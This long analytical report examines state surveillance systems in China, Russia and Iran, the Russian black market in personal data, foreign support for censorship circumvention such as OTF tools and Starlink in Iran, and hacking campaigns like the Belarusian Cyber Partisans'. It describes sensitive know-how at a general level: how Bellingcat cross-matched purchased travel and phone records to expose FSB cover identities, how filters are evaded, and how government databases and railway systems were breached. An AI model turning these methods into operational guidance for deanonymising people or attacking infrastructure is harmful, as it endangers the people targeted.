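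Officials can search for people by name, ID number, building address or household utility account. They need a superior's approval to open a "full profile", but it is unclear how much this rule protects people. In February 2018 a village party secretary in Tekes county, one of the two counties in the Xinjiang Police Files, demonstrated the system to his superior. He picked a household at random, and a technician immediately brought up its coordinates and information about the family.

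A false entry in such a system could affect someone everywhere the system is used. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim moved freely for a week after his release from detention, then set off an alarm as he entered a mall. Police told him they updated the list every day and that he should avoid public places. An intruder able to edit that list could make the same alarm go off for a loyal official.

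### The arithmetic of a breach

Joining databases concentrates risk in the same way as relying on a single security product. Suppose, using invented figures, that ten databases each hold a tenth of a government's records and each has an independent 10 percent chance of a complete breach in a given year. The chance that all ten stay safe is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, so the chance of at least one breach is about 65 percent. The chance of losing all ten is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If the government joins them into one database with the same 10 percent risk, a breach becomes much less likely, but any breach exposes all the records.

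As with the security products, the average total loss is the same whether the state runs ten separate platforms (1 percent each) or one integrated platform (10 percent).

| Arrangement | Chance of some breach in a year | Chance of losing everything | Average share of records lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate databases with independent risks | 65% | One in ten billion | 10% |
| One joined database | 10% | 10% | 10% |
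| Ten databases that open with one password, which has a 10% chance of theft | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Ten databases with about half their risk from shared software | 43% | 5% | About 10% |
| One joined database with better protection | 3% | 3% | 3% |

The third and fourth rows show how easily a government can lose the benefit of separate databases. If one stolen password opens all ten, they are as exposed as a single database. In the fourth row, each database has its own 5 percent risk, and a flaw in software they all use adds another 5 percent risk of losing all ten at once. Separation may therefore protect ten agencies much less than it appears to if they all buy the same approved domestic software.

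A joined database might also be easier to protect, because one good security team can guard it. If that reduces the risk to 3 percent, the average loss falls too. But the joined database will have more users and attract more determined attackers, so its risk could just as easily rise.

Separation can also make a system harder to switch off. Sania and colleagues rate Xinjiang's platform and Moscow's Sfera as the most centralized of the six systems they compared. The most fragmented was the network of number-plate cameras that Flock Safety runs for American police forces, businesses and neighborhoods, and they found that its scattered ownership makes it hard to dismantle collectively. Their concern was regulation, but a saboteur would face a similar difficulty unless a single company's software or servers offered a way into the whole network.

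The arithmetic assumes that a tenth of the records is worth a tenth of the whole. But joined records can be worth more than the same records kept apart, because they can show, for example, that the owner of one phone also drives a particular car. A thief who steals two separate databases can make the same connection if both use the same ID numbers. A single breach can also expose some secrets. If an undercover officer appears in all ten databases, the 65 percent chance of at least one breach matters more to him than the tiny chance that all ten are breached.

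### Divided agencies and the fear of coups

Dictators also have a political reason to keep their security agencies apart. Greitens argues in *Dictators and their Secret Police* that they face a "coercive dilemma", because they can't have the best protection against both coups and popular unrest. Guarding against a coup requires several competing agencies recruited from narrow social groups, so that no security chief becomes too powerful, while guarding against unrest requires a unified agency with roots throughout society. Saddam Hussein had several intelligence agencies and four separate military forces with no common coordinator, while East Germany relied on the Stasi.

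Greitens argues that fragmented agencies are worse at collecting the information needed to pick out individual opponents, and that their incentives push them toward violence. A unified agency can rely more on surveillance and early arrests. Chile's military regime moved from a fragmented system to a unified one in 1977, and its violence declined over time. This fits the argument, although the regime may also have had fewer organized opponents left to attack.

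The political scientist Joseph Wright objects that Greitens treats the design as the ruler's decision alone, according to an H-Diplo/ISSF review forum. He argues that security agencies anticipate attempts to constrain them and react. If a ruler plans to join police databases, a security chief who expects to lose control of his files to a rival may withhold the most useful ones, or move against the ruler first.

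A joined platform seems to offer a way around the dilemma, because a ruler could keep his agencies divided and combine only their data. The political scientist Minxin Pei, whom Weber cites, says the Chinese leadership maintains several security organizations partly to avoid depending on one source of information. A joined data feed gives the leadership an additional source.

But the agency that runs the platform gains power over the others. In Xinjiang the police run it. The app records officials' locations when they submit information and scores their work, so whoever runs the system can also use it to watch the people who enforce the regime's orders. An agency planning a coup could use such a system to find rival officers and hide its own. The ruler could give a second agency control of the access logs, but he would then have to prevent the two from working together.

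As a middle course, each agency could keep its own database and answer only specific queries from the others, with a limit on how many records any user can request. This would make it harder to steal everything at once, but it would do much less to stop officials from selling records one person at a time, which is common in Russia.

### How buyers identified Navalny's poisoners

Russians call the trade in personal records *probiv*, slang for "punching through". Mediazona's *State of Probiv* (2025) describes a consumer market and a more exclusive one for banks, corporate security departments and private detectives. The exclusive services use leaked databases and pay corrupt officials for direct access to confidential government systems.

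The investigative group Bellingcat and its partners used this market to investigate the August 2020 nerve agent poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Bellingcat's *Hunting the Hunters* (2020) explains that a few hundred euros could buy months of phone records for an officer of the FSB security service. The people who looked up such records by hand were often junior employees of banks, phone companies and police departments.

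The investigators guessed that anyone following Navalny would avoid his flights. They searched passenger lists for people who had flown to Novosibirsk on the day he arrived or the day before, and had tickets from Tomsk to Moscow for the day he left or the day after. This led them to an Aleksey Frolov. He shared a return booking with two other men. One of them, Vladimir Panyaev, was listed in a stranger's phone contacts as "FSB".

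Frolov had a long travel history but no taxpayer number, car or registered home. Panyaev had once flown with an Aleksey Alexandrov. Alexandrov and Frolov had the same birthday, one year apart, and the maiden name of Alexandrov's wife was Frolova. Alexandrov's phone had connected to masts near Navalny's hotels in Novosibirsk and Tomsk. The investigators concluded that Frolov was Alexandrov's cover identity. Bellingcat's *FSB Team of Chemical Weapon Experts Implicated in Alexey Navalny Novichok Poisoning* (2020) says at least five more FSB operatives supported and supervised Alexandrov, Panyaev and a third man.

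The flight, phone and vehicle records came from different sources, which limited what any one seller could supply, but a patient buyer could still combine them, as the investigators did. Combining the records also exposed the cover identities, because a person who flies for years without having an address or a tax number looks suspicious. Bellingcat could check its purchases against dozens of older leaked databases, which the Russian government could no longer alter.

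Secrecy inside the state may have made the poisoning unit easier to find. Bellingcat's Christo Grozev suggested in DW's *Bellingcat on Navalny* that the unit was too isolated to ask other services to delete its data. This is only his explanation, but such a request would have revealed the unit to more people.

A centralized system also failed to keep its data secure. According to Mediazona, the investigation relied heavily on Rozysk-Magistral, a restricted Interior Ministry system that tracks travel between cities. The authorities later arrested at least one police officer in Samara for leaking data from it. In an unrelated case, a stalker used the same system to follow his victim.

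### Russia's campaign against the data trade

Galeotti (2021) observed in *Kremlin Turns on Russia's 'Subversive Transparency'* that by March 2021 the Russian state finally seemed to be trying to suppress the market in trafficked data. The penalties have since become much harsher. A criminal law that took effect in late 2024 allows up to ten years in prison for organized data trafficking.

Some of the suspects appear to come from the agencies that were supposed to protect the data. In July 2025 a Moscow court ordered the detention or house arrest of seven people. Four have the same names as people who have worked at the Interior Ministry center that manages its databases, though this does not prove they are the same people. Later that month, police arrested two men over Solaris, a service that sold reports on individuals. One was a former Defense Ministry employee, and the other's lawyer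 said his client had a connection to the special services, according to Mediazona's *Breached* (2025).

According to the state news agency RIA Novosti, an Interior Ministry official said in June 2026 that the authorities had shut down five such services. The official also said that Solaris had held data on 112 million citizens. If that figure is right, private traders had built a combined database covering most of Russia's population.

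The agencies that shut the services down included the Interior Ministry's Bureau of Special Technical Measures, some of whose own officers have reportedly sold data. In September 2026 a court near Moscow sentenced a former member to 13 years in prison for selling a secret database to a hacker, according to Вести.ru, which cites a report based on two unnamed sources. A St Petersburg court gave the head of a local section eight and a half years for selling the call and location records of 261 phone subscribers in 2023 and 2024. NSN's *В Петербурге полицейского и детектива осудили за продажу данных 261 абонента* reports that a private detective paid 25.2 million roubles for the records, about 97,000 per subscriber. The officer received 9.62 million, and a middleman kept the rest.

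Sellers can also mislead anyone who checks the access logs. Kommersant's *Полиция задержала создателя Telegram-канала по продаже данных россиян* describes a service that employed recruiters as well as the people who extracted the data. In another case reported by Kommersant, a St Petersburg policeman sold foreigners' records and had an unwitting assistant look them up with personal logins. The logs could show which account made each search, but not who sold the results.

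The campaign has had some effect. Meduza's *‘Too much is slipping through’* (2025) reports that prices have soared and risks have grown, making things harder for both criminals and anti-corruption activists. Higher prices probably deter foreign intelligence services least, since even 97,000 roubles would be a trivial amount for them to pay for information on a general's movements.

Official claims of victory are much less credible. A senior member of parliament said leaks of personal data were 13 times lower in 2025 than in 2024. Kolomychenko (2026), in *Russia's Cyberfraud Epidemic Is Now a Political Issue*, notes that the internet regulator, Roskomnadzor, counted 135 leaked databases in 2024, so the claim implies only ten or eleven in 2025. Yet by October 2025 a minister had acknowledged 65 leaks and Roskomnadzor more than 100. These counts include company databases, so they are weak evidence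 of how many police officers sell records.

Roskomnadzor said in February 2026 that Telegram was deleting up to 100 data-selling services a week, but that this had not fundamentally changed the situation, according to The Moscow Times' *Roskomnadzor Accuses Telegram of Enabling Black Market of Personal Data* (2026). The regulator was restricting Telegram at the time, so it had reason to stress the company's failures.

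The crackdown may also have reduced the government's influence over the traders. The journalist Andrei Zakharov, who studies the market, says that its main operators have moved abroad, where they no longer fear arrest or feel bound by informal agreements with the FSB. The Ukrainian site dev.ua, which reports his view, adds that a Russian border service database has leaked online. One service, Himera, moved its employees out of Russia and cut off the Russian security agencies that had been using it.

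### Which way governments are moving

China is linking more of its police data. Weber writes that the effort began within cities and now extends across two groups of provinces, one around Beijing and the other around Shanghai. Together they cover about 283 million people, a fifth of the population, and he expects a national command center soon. Integration is still incomplete because cities and provinces bought technology from different companies, and their systems don't always work together. In 2017, officials in Xinjiang still had to record by hand that a missing person had left the region, which suggested to Human Rights Watch that the region's platform wasn't linked to those elsewhere.

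Joining the data could also create a political problem for the Chinese leadership. The security agencies have long tolerated complaints about local officials because these complaints deflect anger from the central government. Weber expects that if Beijing can see what happens in every city, citizens will ask why it does nothing about their complaints.

Russia also seems to be moving toward integration. Its Sfera system already draws on records from outside the police, and Sania and colleagues found in 2026 that both Sfera and Xinjiang's platform were still expanding. The Russian government has responded to the data trade mainly with arrests, fines and stricter security rules. These may discourage sellers, but they don't reduce the amount of data an intruder can reach.

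It is less clear whether Iran is moving towards a single platform. The Nazer app links a car's number plate to its owner's phone, and the security services had combined Tehran's camera feeds before Israel exploited them. Neither fact shows whether the police, the courts and the Revolutionary Guards are merging their files. The camera hack gave Iran an obvious reason to separate its systems, but joining them would help it identify protesters quickly.

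## What democracies do against foreign repression systems

Foreign governments can also affect how well an enforcement system works. The least intrusive way is to give people tools for getting past censorship, which leaves the regime's equipment alone. Cutting surveillance companies off from parts, customers and banks is more intrusive, and breaking into a foreign filter or police database to disable it is the most intrusive. Democracies publish their budgets for circumvention tools and the names of the companies they sanction, but they say almost nothing about sabotage.

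### Getting past a filter

A virtual private network (VPN) encrypts a user's traffic and sends it to a server abroad, which fetches blocked websites for the user. Censors can see the connection to that server but not what the user is reading, so they try to identify and block such servers. TechRadar's *From age verification to weakening encryption* reports that the research group Freedom House found authorities doing this in 21 of the 72 countries it covers. Blocking websites can also drive people to VPNs. When Venezuela's government cut off Signal, X and independent news sites, Proton's VPN became the country's most downloaded app (European University Institute, 2025).

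Psiphon, a free app, uses a large, changing set of servers and disguises its traffic in several ways, so users have other routes when one fails. Tor is slower but protects users' identities better. It sends traffic through three volunteer-run computers, each of which removes one layer of encryption. The first operator can see who the user is and the last can see which site she visits, but neither can see both. These computers are publicly listed and therefore easy to block, so Tor also has unlisted entry points called bridges.

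Censors keep adapting to circumvention tools. After Myanmar's coup in 2021, Geedge built a tool to find the servers that Psiphon's app connects to, then tested the method for Ethiopia. Lantern cites measurements showing that access to Psiphon in Myanmar was "highly limited" from June 2024 to March 2025. Even so, Psiphon gained users during the country's worst disruptions, because commercial VPNs failed first. Lantern concludes that grant-funded tools are more resilient than commercial ones that don't invest in evading censors. Lantern has an interest in that conclusion because it makes a circumvention tool itself, but the order in which the tools failed supports it.

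### Paying for the tools

Much of the money comes from the Open Technology Fund (OTF), a non-profit that the US Congress finances through the US Agency for Global Media. Hogg (2026), in *Renewing Support for the Open Technology Fund*, cites the agency's figure of up to 46 million monthly users of OTF-supported circumvention tools in fiscal year 2024. illuminem, summarizing a Washington Post report, says the fund provided tools to more than 6 million people in China and 18 million in Iran. The Iranian figure would be about a fifth of the country's population.

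OTF puts the average cost of its large-scale tools at seven cents per user per month. At that rate, serving 46 million users for a year would cost about $39 million, nearly all of the fund's $43.5 million appropriation for 2025. The appropriation also had to cover research and other projects, so 46 million was probably a peak rather than a typical month. Hogg was asking Congress for more money, and his figures come from OTF and its parent agency, but the tools would still be cheap at several times the stated cost.

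OTF also supports Geneva, a program that automatically searches for ways past a filter. It makes small random changes to the way a computer sends its data, then keeps and combines the changes that get the data through. This could shorten the time it takes to find a way around a new block.

In March 2025 the Trump administration tried to end the fund's grant. OTF sued, and the agency withdrew the termination just before a hearing, then withheld the payments for April, May and June, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Open Technology Fund v. Lake*. In June, federal judge Royce Lamberth ordered the agency to pay. He ordered it to pay again in November, when nearly $20 million was at stake, as Bloomberg Law's *Open Technology Fund Succeeds in Bid for US Agency’s Payments* (2025) reported. He ruled fully in OTF's favor in March 2026, and by late July OTF had received its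 whole 2025 appropriation.

The funding delay did damage that the money could not undo. The Open Technology Fund's *Plaintiff's Motion for Further Preliminary Injunctive Relief* (2025) states that OTF had received more than 1,030 applications since March 2025 and could not fund any of them. In its November ruling, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) listed stalled work that included VPNs for Iran and tools for communicating during internet blackouts. Iran shut down its internet six weeks later, and it is impossible to know whether any of those tools would have been ready in time without the delay.

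Congress gave OTF $40.5 million for 2026, out of $643 million for international broadcasting, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. For 2027, the administration proposed moving funding for the whole field into a $238 million State Department account, with no guaranteed amount for any particular grantee. Hogg supports the reorganization but wants Congress to reserve at least $60 million for OTF.

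### Starlink in Iran

On 8 January 2026, during nationwide protests, the Iranian government cut off almost all internet access in the country. The monitoring group NetBlocks measured a 98 percent drop in connectivity, according to Total Telecom's *Iran jams Starlink, enters fourth day of internet blackout* (2026). VPNs and Tor were of little use because they need at least one working connection to the outside. Chatham House's *Iran's internet shutdown signals a new stage of digital isolation* (2026) says that, unlike earlier blackouts, this one did not leave gaps or spare banking and local apps.

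Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, does not depend on Iran's cables. A terminal on a roof exchanges radio signals with satellites about 550 kilometers up, which relay them to ground stations elsewhere. SatNews (2026) reports that Iranians had about 50,000 to 100,000 smuggled terminals, and that SpaceX stopped charging Iranian users on 13 January. If ten people shared each terminal (an invented figure), Starlink could have served at most a million people in a country of 90 million. That is too few to replace the internet but enough to get videos out. In Newswav's *How Iran is ‘jamming’ Starlink satellites to stop horror of protest crackdown*, the researcher Mahsa Alimardani thought most of what reached the outside world without the regime's approval had come through Starlink.

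The Iranian authorities tried to block Starlink by jamming. They could jam the satellites' own frequencies or GPS, which a terminal uses to find its location before it connects. Alimardani and an electronic warfare specialist quoted by Supercluster both thought Iran had jammed GPS. According to Euronews (2026), the group Filter.Watch found that up to 40 percent of data packets were lost in some parts of Tehran. A figure of 80 percent also circulated, but Militarnyi's *Persian Tales of a Thousand and One Starlinks* (2026) traces it to anonymous user reports passed on by an Iranian digital rights expert. At 40 percent loss, a video call would probably be useless, but a patient user might still be able to send a short clip.

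Police were also looking for Starlink users, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Iran Is Hunting Down Starlink Users to Stop Protest Videos* (2026). The internet analyst Doug Madory told CNN, in comments carried by Fakti's *Iranian authorities may be jamming Starlink terminals*, that a terminal has to transmit and anyone with the right receiver can track the signal. Owning a terminal can bring six months to two years in prison, and importing more than ten can bring up to ten years. But Iran told a UN telecommunications board in November 2025 that it was struggling to locate and disable the terminals, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis (2026).

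After the protest crackdown, the United States smuggled about 6,000 more Starlink terminals into Iran, the first it had sent there directly. Officials took some of the money from other internet freedom projects in Iran, according to the Wall Street Journal account in To Vima's *U.S. Smuggled Thousands of Starlink Terminals Into Iran After Protest Crackdown*. Particle News' *US Smuggled Thousands of Starlink Terminals Into Iran, Officials Tell WSJ* reports that support lapsed for two of the five US-backed VPN providers there.

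The value of this trade depends on how often Iran shuts down the internet completely. The State Department bought nearly 7,000 terminals. If each cost $500 (an invented price), the same $3.5 million would have bought a year of VPN access for about four million people at OTF's seven cents per person a month. The VPNs would help far more people than the terminals on an ordinary day, but almost nobody during a total blackout.

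The war that began on 28 February brought another blackout within weeks, which strengthens the case for terminals. The Tor Project's *User Support Report for March 2026* (2026) describes a near-total shutdown in which most common circumvention tools had stopped working. The project offered users a tool that hides data inside the lookups that translate website names into addresses. The tool is slow and works only while the censors let such lookups out of the country.

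### Denying equipment and money

The United States and the European Union have put several surveillance companies on trade blacklists or frozen their assets. In the cases examined, this has had little effect on the regimes that buy from them. Hikvision kept growing, and Geedge replaced Sandvine in Pakistan.

Sanctions have had more effect on some sellers. Sandvine depended on Western customers and suppliers, so the American blacklisting threatened its whole business. It promised to leave 56 countries it classed as undemocratic, and the Commerce Department took it off the list in October 2024. After the US Treasury sanctioned the makers of the Predator spyware in 2024, Recorded Future saw Predator's known servers dwindle, then reappear. A Chinese exporter that sells to Myanmar's junta has much less to lose in the West than Sandvine did.

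Broad sanctions can also hurt the people they are meant to help. American companies long avoided offering online services to Iranians for fear of breaking sanctions law. In September 2022, the Treasury widened an exemption so that companies could provide more communication tools.

Anastasopoulos and Lian recommend sanctions for abuses of surveillance technology, but they put publicity first. They want democracies to document surveillance systems' mistakes, such as the red health codes in Henan, because people who believe that the state sees everything will censor themselves. Publicity costs little and requires no hacking, but stories about failures could mislead people into taking risks with systems that usually work, such as Moscow's metro cameras.

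### Disabling the systems

The American government has at least considered attacking a censorship system. In July 2015, The New York Times reported that US intelligence agencies were discussing how to breach the Great Firewall in response to China's theft of the personnel records of more than 20 million Americans. The aim was to show China's leaders that their control over political debate could be at risk. There is no public evidence that anyone tried it.

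The closest known American operations had targets other than repression systems. In 2018 US Cyber Command cut the internet connection of a Russian company that was spreading political propaganda to Americans. In 2019 it attacked a database that Iran's Revolutionary Guards used to plan attacks on oil tankers. Israel hacked Tehran's cameras to watch through them rather than disable them. In June 2025 Israel bombed Evin prison and described the strike as an attack on the regime's machinery of repression. The strike killed dozens of people, including prisoners and visiting relatives.

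No democracy appears to have acknowledged hacking another country's internet filter or police database to disable it. Such an attack could have happened without being acknowledged, since an outage can look like an equipment fault or the work of activists, and both governments may prefer not to correct that impression.

Supporters of disruption can point out that it protects people who would never dare to install an illegal app. If a filter fails for a day, everyone can read what they like without needing a satellite terminal on the roof that the police could find. Disabling face matching during a protest could also keep participants out of prison.

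The benefit of disabling a repression system may be short-lived, because engineers can restore a database from a backup, and police can match faces later if they have kept the video. A failed filter may also stop traffic instead of letting it through, which could cut off hospitals and banks. A government that loses its filter may shut down the country's whole internet.

### Sovereignty and non-intervention

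International law forbids states from coercing each other on matters each is entitled to decide for itself, such as its political system. The International Court of Justice applied this rule in 1986 in Nicaragua's case against the United States. It held that arming, training and funding rebels was unlawful intervention, but that humanitarian aid given without discrimination was not.

On that reasoning, offering a VPN to anyone who wants one is probably lawful, since it doesn't force the government to do anything. Smuggling terminals to activists who oppose the regime is harder to classify, because terminals aren't weapons but the aid is selective. Disabling a police database to help protesters overthrow a government looks much more like coercion. An advocate would reply that a government has no right to decide to persecute its citizens, so stopping it doesn't interfere with anything the law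 protects.

Governments also disagree about whether an intrusion can be illegal without coercion. Britain said in 2018 that it did not accept a separate rule against violating sovereignty through cyber operations. France said in 2019 that a hack with effects on another country's territory may violate that country's sovereignty. If France is right, disabling a foreign filter is probably illegal even if it coerces nobody. Neither view clearly prohibits peacetime spying, so governments have a legal reason to spy on a system rather than disable it.

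A state may sometimes break a rule in response to an earlier illegal act against it. This would have been a weak justification for attacking the Great Firewall in 2015, because the theft of personnel records was espionage. It is also uncertain whether a state can use this justification on behalf of another country's dissidents.

Iran asked the board of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, to make the United States and Norway, where Starlink is registered, block the service in Iran. The union's rules require a transmitter to have a license from the country it operates in, so Iran's complaint had a legal basis. One delegation answered that terminals smuggled into Iran were a problem of Iranian border control and outside the union's scope. Advocates of open access also cite the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which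 Iran has ratified and which protects the right to receive information "regardless of frontiers". But the covenant allows restrictions for national security, which is how Iran would defend a ban.

### Foreign agents, users and retaliation

Foreign help lets a regime call its opponents foreign agents. After news of the smuggled Starlink terminals came out, Torre News' *US smuggled Starlinks into Iran amid riots* (2026) presented the smuggling as proof of Tehran's claims about foreign interference. *US Smuggled Thousands of Starlink Terminals Into Iran During Protests* adds that the smuggling contradicted the Trump administration's denials of material support for the protesters.

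Supporters reply that Iran makes this accusation anyway, and it had banned Starlink in 2025, months before the first American delivery. But more people may believe the accusation when American officials confirm a covert delivery. A wavering officer who dismisses the usual propaganda may still take notice of that confirmation. Open programs carry less of this risk, because Congress has published OTF's budget for years and anyone can use the tools, including people who support the government.

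Users face a more immediate danger. Police in Indian-administered Jammu and Kashmir searched people's phones for VPN apps and began security proceedings against hundreds of users, according to TechRadar's *2025 was the worst year on record for internet shutdowns* (2026). A satellite dish is much harder to hide than an app. The best answer to this concern is that adults can decide for themselves whether to take the risk, but they need honest information about how easily the police can find them. When officials in Washington move money from VPNs to satellite terminals, they make part of that decision for users.

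Disrupting foreign repression systems might also invite retaliation in kind. American wiretapping systems have been as vulnerable as other countries', and a government whose internet filter has been attacked could disable a police database in Ohio and justify it as a defense of human rights. Advocates of disruption answer that Russia and China already hack democracies without needing a justification. That is true of spying, but openly disabling another country's police systems for political reasons would still set a new precedent, and democracies have many such systems that could be attacked.

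### Reading or breaking

An intelligence service that can disable a police database can usually read it too, and will probably lose that access if it disables the database. The US military and the CIA disagreed over a similar choice in 2008, the Washington Post reported in 2010. The CIA and the Saudi government had set up an online forum to uncover terrorist plots. The military concluded that extremists were using it to plan attacks on American troops in Iraq, and took it down over the CIA's objections. The CIA lost a source of intelligence, and the operation accidentally disrupted more than 300 servers in Saudi Arabia, Germany and Texas.

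Dissidents have even less influence than a rival agency over whether an intelligence service uses its access to help them or keeps it secret. A service that has spent years getting into a secret police database may learn who is about to be arrested and not warn them, because the police would find an empty apartment and realize they have a leak. Its government could argue that the same access might prevent a war or reveal a nuclear program, which would save far more people than disabling a censorship filter for a few days.

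An intelligence service can sometimes save a dissident with a warning, without disrupting the enforcement system it is spying on. Since 2015, a directive has required American intelligence agencies to warn people, including foreigners, of plans to kill, seriously injure or kidnap them. But an ordinary arrest may not qualify, and agencies can waive the duty to warn in order to protect their sources. A service is most likely to choose disruption when it expects to lose its access anyway or when a war has begun.

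### Finding out whether the help matters

User counts measure how many people a tool reaches but not what they do with it. Low numbers can also mislead. The Tor Project received 108 requests for help from Farsi speakers in February 2026 and 33 in March, probably because people could not get online to ask.

In an experiment published in 2019, the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave about 1,800 university students in Beijing free tools for bypassing censorship. Nearly half did not use them, and almost none of the others spent time on blocked foreign news sites. When the researchers also encouraged some students to read such news for a while, many kept reading it, which had lasting effects on their knowledge and political views. Access alone did little for these students, who had little reason to look for news. Iranians in the middle of an uprising have much more reason, so the result may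 not apply to them.

The cuts to Iran's VPN providers may have created a natural experiment. Researchers could compare customers of the two providers that reportedly lost support with customers of the other three, to see whether the first group stopped reaching blocked sites or just switched apps. The comparison would be unfair if officials dropped the weaker providers first.

To test whether Starlink changes events, researchers should compare towns that had many terminals before a blackout with similar towns that had few. If it does, the towns with more terminals should produce more verified footage, and their protests should last longer or spread further. Smugglers send terminals where activists are already strong, so researchers would have to account for that, perhaps by studying towns whose shipments customs officers happened to seize. They would also need to count how many users the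 police arrested for each terminal in service, because anyone deciding whether to accept one would want to know.

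## Whether technical attacks can bring down a government without mass defection

Hackers have stolen many of the Belarusian police's records, and hacked cameras helped Israel kill Iran's supreme leader. In Syria, someone planted spyware on army officers' phones months before Bashar al-Assad fell. These three countries are the best available test of whether technical attacks can bring down a government, or whether people have to change sides first.

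| Country | What the attackers hit | Who changed sides | Who ruled in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarus | Police databases, wiretap recordings, railway computers | Some police officers, many of whom left the country | Alexander Lukashenko, as before |
| Iran | The supreme leader and about 40 other senior officials | No major institution | The dead leader's son, with stronger Revolutionary Guards |
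| Syria | Officers' phones | Much of the army deserted | Ahmed al-Sharaa, who led the rebels |

### The Cyber Partisans' campaign in Belarus

After Lukashenko claimed victory in the August 2020 presidential election, hundreds of thousands of people protested and the police detained tens of thousands, according to the Associated Press's *Belarus’ authoritarian leader pardons 28 political prisoners to ease ties* (2026). In September, anonymous technology workers calling themselves the Cyber Partisans began defacing government websites. They also published the names and addresses of police officers who had reportedly beaten demonstrators. In 2021 the group had about 15 members, only four of whom did the hacking, according to MIT Technology Review's *Hackers are trying to topple Belarus’s dictator, with help from the inside*.

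The hackers succeeded partly because defectors from the police helped them. In October 2020, about a dozen former officers who had moved to Warsaw founded BYPOL, short for Belarus Police. One was Aliaksandr Azarau, a lieutenant colonel who said he had witnessed election fraud and resigned after receiving unlawful orders. In December the Cyber Partisans asked BYPOL how the police and intelligence agencies worked. The officers explained how the government's databases were organized, helped process the stolen data and identified people in recordings of phone calls. BYPOL also said it had hundreds of members and contacts still working in the security agencies.

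The biggest theft became public in the summer of 2021. CEPA, an American think tank, lists what the group took:

- The national passport database, including a restricted section on employees of the KGB, as the Belarusian secret police is still called.
- Traffic police records on every vehicle and its owner, including vehicles the secret services used.
- Ten years of emergency calls, with the personal details of people who had informed on neighbors and co-workers.
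- Terabytes of tapped phone calls, in which the security forces had recorded their own people, from local police officers to the interior minister.
- The Interior Ministry's personnel files, with each employee's disciplinary record.

The group also said it had suspended more than 125,000 traffic fines. Many Interior Ministry services were unavailable from 8 to 16 July. The ministry blamed an "abnormal heatwave", so the hackers named their break-in Operation Heatwave.

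Journalists confirmed that the passport data was real. DW's *Belarus hackers vow to overthrow regime* (2021) describes a test in which the group looked up a Belarusian DW employee. Within minutes it produced the employee's photographs, address and parents' details, including a typing error from the passport. DW also saw screenshots of a police database called "Street Riots", which reportedly listed almost 39,000 people. The group's claims about how much else it had taken are harder to check.

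Besides publishing secrets, the Cyber Partisans planned cyberattacks that, according to their spokesperson, would paralyze as much of the security forces as possible, sabotage weak points in the infrastructure and protect protesters. The plan used hacking to support a mass uprising rather than replace it. Opposition groups called the point when such attacks would coincide with a new uprising "Moment X", and it had not come by late 2026.

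BYPOL, meanwhile, used facial recognition, one of the state's own methods, against the state. *Belarus's New Revolutionaries* (Gallagher, 2022) reports that the group built a facial recognition system from about 10 million stolen passport and driver's license photographs. BYPOL used it to identify police officers in videos of attacks on protesters and to check whether people it met were spies. With that many photographs, even a hypothetical false-match rate of one in a million would produce about ten false matches per search. BYPOL's former officers could check some matches against what they knew, but a mistake could still lead people to treat an innocent man as a torturer.

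### The railway attack and the KGB files

In January 2022 Russia moved troops into Belarus by rail before invading Ukraine. On 24 January the Cyber Partisans announced that they had encrypted some of the railway's servers, databases and office computers. They offered the decryption keys in return for the release of 50 political prisoners in poor health and the withdrawal of Russian troops. According to Global Voices, the group said it had left the automation and safety systems alone to avoid accidents.

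The attack shut down electronic ticketing, and railway employees said it stopped trains in several cities. But the Russian troops stayed and the government released none of the prisoners. Sergei Voitehowich, a former railway employee who helps run a forum for dissident workers, told Gallagher that the hacks and BYPOL's physical sabotage together disrupted the transport of Russian military equipment for a week in March. By July he thought the railway had repaired about 90 percent of its systems. Nobody has independently verified his account, although the railway announced 50 extra ticket offices while it made repairs.

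SecurityWeek's *Hackers Claim to Have Infiltrated Belarus' Main Security Service* says the group attacked the railway three times in 2022 and took control of its signals. The claim about the signals conflicts with the group's own statement about the January attack, unless it refers to one of the other two attacks.

In April 2024 the Cyber Partisans claimed to have downloaded the personal files of more than 8,600 KGB employees. As evidence they published the KGB website's database, server logs and list of administrators. They also launched a Telegram chatbot that let Belarusians check whether a person in a photograph worked for the KGB. The authorities did not comment, but the agency's website showed only a message that it was under development.

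The campaign was so large that some people suspected a foreign government was behind it. The security researcher Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade warned in January 2022 that states can pose as activists, but concluded that the Cyber Partisans looked like a grassroots group. One member told Gallagher that no government financed or controlled them.

### Why Lukashenko remained

The stolen records could have made officers doubt the regime. Officers could hear superiors planning arrests, learn that their own phones had been tapped, and see that the state couldn't protect their identities. Yet the security forces as a whole kept following orders. No one can know how many would have refused if they hadn't feared punishment, but the timing of the leaks and the defectors' choices help explain why few refused openly.

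Operation Heatwave came almost a year after the largest protests. By then the police had crushed the demonstrations, and leading opposition figures were in prison or abroad. An officer who read the leaks in 2021 and refused an order could no longer hope to join a crowd of hundreds of thousands. The delay was unintended, since the Cyber Partisans formed only after the protests had begun and then needed months to break into government systems.

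Many of the officers who objected had also left the country. In Warsaw they were safer and could help the hackers, but they could no longer refuse orders in Minsk or persuade colleagues there to refuse them. Their departure may have made the remaining force more reliable. BYPOL claimed to have contacts still inside, who could partly offset this loss, but only by staying secret, which prevented them from setting an example for wavering colleagues.

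Publishing officers' names may have tied the guilty more closely to Lukashenko while driving others away from him, but nobody has measured either effect. The hackers' representative said in 2024 that those who carried out political repression would be punished. That demand is reasonable, but it gives an officer who has beaten prisoners little reason to change sides.

Lukashenko also had help from Russia. In August 2020 Vladimir Putin said he had formed a reserve of Russian police to send to Belarus if necessary. An officer who considered refusing orders had to consider that Russians might come to do the job instead.

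The government could also work around its broken computers. Lukashenko told his ministers in August 2021 that if they couldn't protect information on computers, they should write it by hand and put it in drawers. Paper would slow the police down and make it harder to search records on a whole population, but officers could still arrest people from a handwritten list. According to DW, some people had hoped that senior officials would at least lose their jobs over the Interior Ministry hack, but they did not.

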